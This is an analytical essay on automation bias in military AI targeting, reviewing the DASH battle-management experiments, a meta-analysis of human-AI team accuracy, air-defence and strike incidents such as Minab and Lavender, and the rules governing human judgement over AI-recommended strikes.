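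Many of the DASH 2 plans had faults that a reader could easily miss. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target under cloud. Such a plan looks complete unless the reader thinks to check the sensor against the weather. Henley reports that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent, which suggests that many of the algorithm's errors had a common cause.

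The 97 and 48 per cent from DASH 3 compare the best of the tools with the typical human result, so they are not a fair measure of software against planners in general. The official account gives no figures for the other tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems outside the operators' normal training, and gave the operators about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material and an hour to work under pressure. The company behind the best tool had put all the data into a form its software could use. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan.

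Still, people do face unfamiliar problems under pressure in war, and the software's advantage there may be real. More seriously, the accounts do not report how often operators accepted an invalid plan from the software or rejected a valid one, even though Ohlund says humans would still make the final decisions. Operators whose own plans were valid less than half the time might struggle to recognise a bad plan from the software, but finding a fault in a finished plan is often easier than writing one. One participant told DVIDS that some outputs were "about 80% solutions", which at least shows that she was looking for faults.

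Later events have not filled this gap. In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools from the first three DASH events in a larger experiment called MASH that included members of the Space Force (EIN Presswire, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint to Ensure Mission Dominance*). In July Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). Researchers at a further DASH event collected data on operators' workload (ExecutiveGov, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). If the Air Force publishes those data alongside error rates, they could show whether the tools leave people more time to check.

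### When a person with AI beats the better of the two

To judge whether a human reviewer adds anything, we need to know the accuracy of people alone, the software alone and the two together. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis in 2024 of 106 experiments that reported all three. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39).

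The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In an experiment on classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. The people judging reviews evidently overruled the AI too often when it was right, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did.

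If the pattern held for the best tool in DASH 3, planners using it would do much better than planners alone but worse than the tool alone. That would not settle whether to keep the planners. The tool achieved its 97 per cent on carefully prepared data, and its accuracy could fall in the field without anyone noticing immediately. Average accuracy also counts a wasted missile and a strike on a hospital as one error each, so a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy might still be worth having if they reliably stopped the worst mistakes. The meta-analysis cannot show whether reviewers do that.

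The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them tested AI much weaker than today's. With better AI, a human reviewer would lower average accuracy on more tasks, unless people also get better at knowing when to overrule it. Feedback may help with that. Julian Berger and colleagues re-analysed the same research and found better results in experiments that told people after each decision whether they had been right. Explanations tended to help when people also had this feedback and to do harm when they did not. Other differences between the experiments could explain some of this, but it agrees with the effect of feedback in the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues.

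The type of task may matter too. Human-AI combinations made worse decisions than the better of the two working alone. They did slightly better than either alone on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, but that gain could have been due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Drawing up a battle plan is partly creative work and approving one is a decision, so AI drafts might help a planner but not someone reviewing the same drafts.

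Only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, fixed in advance. In nearly all the others, both worked on the same question and the person usually made the final decision. A targeting cell could instead have software search the imagery and have officers who haven't seen its recommendation judge whether civilians are present. Three experiments are too few to show whether this would work better than asking an officer to approve the software's finished answer.

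## What the experiments can say about real operations

The West Point cadets spent about 12 minutes on the aircraft task, received wrong advice about half the time and could not hurt anyone. An officer who approves strikes may use one system for months, seldom learn of its mistakes, and work for a commander who wants targets quickly. The officer may also have no way to see the evidence behind a recommendation. Most of these differences probably make people defer more to the software, but some are much better supported than others.

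### How operations differ from simulators

Errors are rarer in operations than in experiments, because no army would keep software that was wrong half the time. Rarer errors should make people defer to the software more, since people are worse at catching the errors of a machine that is steadily accurate. Researchers use frequent errors partly because rare ones are hard to study. The cadets had roughly 519 easier rounds with AI advice, so if the AI had been wrong in 2 per cent of them, the whole study would have contained about ten wrong recommendations. The cadets followed wrong advice in about 8 per cent of trials, and they would probably follow it more often if it came from a system that was nearly always right.

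Real consequences could push people's decisions in either direction. In signal detection terms, the harm an error would do should move a person's threshold but not the weight they give the machine. A ship's crew that holds fire may be killed, so danger pushes them towards "hostile" whatever the software reports. An officer approving a planned strike on a building can usually wait. In the Israeli experiments, participants were especially wary of AI when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This suggests that high stakes make people less deferential in such cases, although no real lives were at stake in these experiments either.

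Months of use probably make people defer more to a machine, though the evidence is thin. The theory of learned carelessness predicts this, but in the two-hour life-support simulation a longer run of correct diagnoses made no detectable difference. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested Autopilot in 2016 and missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. They also cite research in which drivers misunderstood or misused such systems after only a few encounters, so the problem may not take months to develop. Long use could instead teach people where a machine fails, but only if they find out about its failures, and an officer may never learn who was in a building.

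Rank and orders probably make people accept more of a machine's recommendations, whatever they think of the machine. A lieutenant who rejects a target sent by headquarters contradicts a superior as well as the software. None of the experiments with soldiers tested this effect. An order to verify every target could have the opposite effect, if people had enough time to do the checks.

The best-supported difference between the experiments and real operations is that real approvers often cannot inspect the evidence. People in the drone-strike simulation, who had to rely on memory, deferred to the machine far more than cadets who could see the aircraft, though the two groups also differed in other ways. An officer who sees only coordinates and the label "military compound" has even less information for checking the machine than the people in the simulation had.

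The low deference in the experiments with soldiers therefore mostly shows what trained people do when they can see the target and know the adviser may be wrong.

### Two air-defence crews

Real incidents can test this account only roughly. Investigators study the errors that people let through and seldom those they caught, so they can learn how a failure happens but not how often it happens.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. According to Kahn and colleagues, in some of that year's Patriot incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. Later researchers attributed this commission error to automation bias.

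The crews had also done much of what the Army had taught them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode, and critics said that crews were trained with rote drills instead of practice in judgement. In a 2005 review of the system's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described a series of failures, "some human and some machine", and faulted the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. A crew with a few seconds to decide and no training in when to doubt a track might well fire even if its members did not especially trust the computer.

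The USS Vincennes is the standard example of the opposite error. In July 1988 its crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correct data showing a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, had been warned of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark a year earlier.

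This was algorithm aversion only if the crew noticed the system's output and chose not to trust it. Kahn and colleagues write in their West Point paper that the crew rejected the output, but the earlier *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which shares an author, says only that they did not seem to recognise the information. If they misread the display under stress, they were not distrusting the machine, and following its output might have led them to hold fire. The earlier paper's description better fits the crew's false report that the aircraft was descending, since people who had read the altitude and disbelieved it would presumably have mentioned the conflict.

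*AI Safety and Automation Bias* contrasts the Army's preference for automatic operation with the Navy's preference for human decisions, and treats both as ways an organisation shapes reliance on automation. That is reasonable, but two disasters 15 years apart cannot show which doctrine is safer. The paper also quotes a Navy training manual as evidence of scepticism towards the equipment, but the manual dates from 1991, so it does not establish what the Vincennes crew had learned in 1988.

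### Lavender in Gaza

Israel used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to search data on suspected militants and recommend targets. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing intelligence officers, reported that personnel often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the outlet's reports that the personnel served as a "rubber stamp" and that the system was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

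The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept.

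The speed of approval is not evidence that officers trusted Lavender too much, although they may have. According to +972, the army had allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why a name was on them. If so, and if commanders knew the error rate, they had accepted up to ten wrong names in every hundred to work faster, and an officer who then approved a name in 20 seconds was carrying out that policy.

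### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described the strike as an American targeting error. The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October and planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

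Outdated data was probably the main cause. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. By about 2017 a wall separated the school from the base. An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a separate system that did not feed the targeting database.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Yet commercial images from 2018, about a year before those, already showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The officials' images may have been older or less detailed than the reports suggest.

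The role of Palantir's Maven software is disputed. The officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. People involved in the investigation said that Maven recommended the site as a first-day target after staff had entered it along with other sites. But *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites a former senior defence official who cautioned against assuming that Maven had nominated the school, because the site had probably been on target lists for years.

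If the officials are right about what the staff expected, this was an omission error, and the experiments with soldiers provide little evidence about such errors. The closest evidence comes from the control-room simulation, in which most people who had received only a warning overlooked the first fault their aid missed.

But the same strike could have happened without any automation bias. Planners working by hand from the same database would have found the same wrong label. Staff also had less time and fewer colleagues to check it. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes. The Defense Department had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. An investigator would need to know whether staff had the time and means to check the label and chose not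 to.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions have caught some anomalies. They also give staff more reason to expect a warning when something is wrong, and so to check less carefully when no warning appears.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence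 report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, which had supplied the cargo information, responded to CNN's questions.

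Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias but acknowledges that nobody outside knows how the analyst reached the conclusion. The analyst may have ignored contrary evidence, or may have had none and failed to look for any. As far as the published accounts show, the officers who read the report did not know that AI had helped to write it until they examined it, so they trusted it as a colleague's work. Training them to be sceptical of machines would not have helped unless someone had told them that a machine was involved.

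Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always presented conclusions without asking where their data came from. AI makes it easier to be confident in a conclusion and harder to see its source. In this case, using AI a second time, for formatting, may have done as much damage as the first use, because it made a chatbot's guess look like a checked report. Officials familiar with the government's AI systems said the government had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

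### An operator's bias or an organisation's instruction

Suppose two officers each approve the same wrong target. The first has orders to check every recommendation but has stopped because the software has been right for weeks. The second is following orders to approve anything the software rates above 90 per cent. In both cases, the incident report will record that the software recommended the target and the officer approved it within seconds.

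Only the first officer has shown automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction, attributing the problem to human error unless standing procedures tell operators to carry out recommendations without critical thought. The two cases need different remedies. Practice with the software's failures might help the first officer. The second needs different orders, and extra training might only make that officer more aware of errors that the orders don't prevent.

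To tell whether officers were following orders or acting from habit or misplaced trust, investigators need the written orders, a log of what each officer opened, and a record of the workload at the time. If officers start opening the evidence and rejecting more targets as soon as a commander requires them to check it, they were probably following orders when they didn't check before. If they still don't look when they have enough time, habit or misplaced trust is a better explanation.

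Many incidents will involve both operators' overtrust and the organizational choices that encourage it. An army that makes automatic firing the default and drills its crews to react quickly will produce operators who trust the system, and it may then describe the result as operator error. According to researchers who studied the Patriot crews, the crews did trust the system, but the Army had done a great deal to create that trust.

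### What the rules require

The main US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it does not clearly cover software like Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve. Its definitions are still in dispute. Tan (July 2026) argued for updating them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

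The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) covers military AI more broadly but is voluntary. It urges states to train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its capabilities and limitations, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024.

The third text is an unfinished draft of elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, which a group of government experts has been writing under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The May 2025 version called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. The December version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), has "prevent and mitigate" instead. The change is unfortunate, because a state cannot know whether it has prevented the bias unless it tries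 to detect it. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, welcomed the clause but asked states to discuss where the risk arises and which measures would work.

The group adopted its final report on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, after objections from states including Russia and the United States. Shortly before the adoption, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias. Its later list of deletions does not include those references, so the automation-bias clause may have survived.

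On 21 November 2026, the convention's members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument but did not decide whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons.

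The table compares the main requirements, including those the experts dropped, with the experimental evidence.

| Requirement | Text | Support from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgement | US directive | Too vague to test as written |
| Training in a system's capabilities and limitations | Political Declaration | Good for practice with failures, poor for warnings alone; no test of lasting effects or of soldiers |
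| Measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias | UN draft, December 2025 | Moderate for answering first and for evidence that is quick to check |
| Individual accountability | UN draft, December 2025 | Mixed: fewer errors among students, no significant effect on airline pilots |
| Explainability | Dropped from UN text | Mixed: explanations that argue for an answer can increase errors |
| Traceability | Dropped from UN text | Largely untested |
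| Reliability | Dropped from UN text | Means fewer machine errors, but people catch a smaller share of them |

A state could comply with the training clause by providing a lecture on the limits of AI, although the simulation evidence better supports practice with a machine's failures.

Traceability is the requirement most relevant to Minab and the Chinese ship, where people needed to know how old the data was or where a conclusion had come from. Displaying this information could help, but it could also backfire, as showing the age of reports seems to have done in the convoy experiment. A seven-year-old photograph is easier to judge than a four-hour-old report, though, and a display could also state a maximum age after which someone must obtain a new photograph. Nobody has tested such a display with people approving strikes.

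### Is human approval a real safeguard?

The head of US Central Command has said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Critics reply that those decisions may involve very little judgement. Gupta writes that "a human signature is not the same thing as human control", and cites a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross that people may become a "human rubber stamp". Witnesses made a similar argument to Congress in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). At a briefing the next month, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that AI was "crowding out human decision-making" in war (Eurasia Review, *AI On Track To 'Crowd Out' Human Decision-Making In Warfare*).

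Some of this criticism goes beyond the evidence. Gupta writes that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people under time pressure corrected the assistant far less often than people without a limit, but they followed its wrong answers about as often. The soldiers in the targeting experiments did not automatically approve the machine's recommendations either.

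Defenders of human approval can also point to cases where it worked. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that his computer's warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on to his superiors. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, though very late.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, takes a position between the two camps. He argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, so they should redesign it and agree now which judgements must stay human. He distinguishes whether a strike would be lawful from whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a local population against the force that carried it out, and no fixed rule settles whether the gain outweighs that harm.

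The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since neither thinks that clicking "approve" is enough. Most importantly, the approver needs a source of evidence that is unaffected by the machine's error. Suppose software is wrong about five targets in every hundred, and four of those errors come from an outdated database. An officer who checks only that database and catches 80 per cent of the other errors will stop fewer than one of the five on average, while one who also has fresh imagery and catches 80 per cent of all errors will stop four.

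That kind of approval takes people and time. A 15-minute check of each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war, done that same day, would have required about 10 reviewers on duty around the clock. Planners could have done much of this work before the war began, when a delay would have done less harm.
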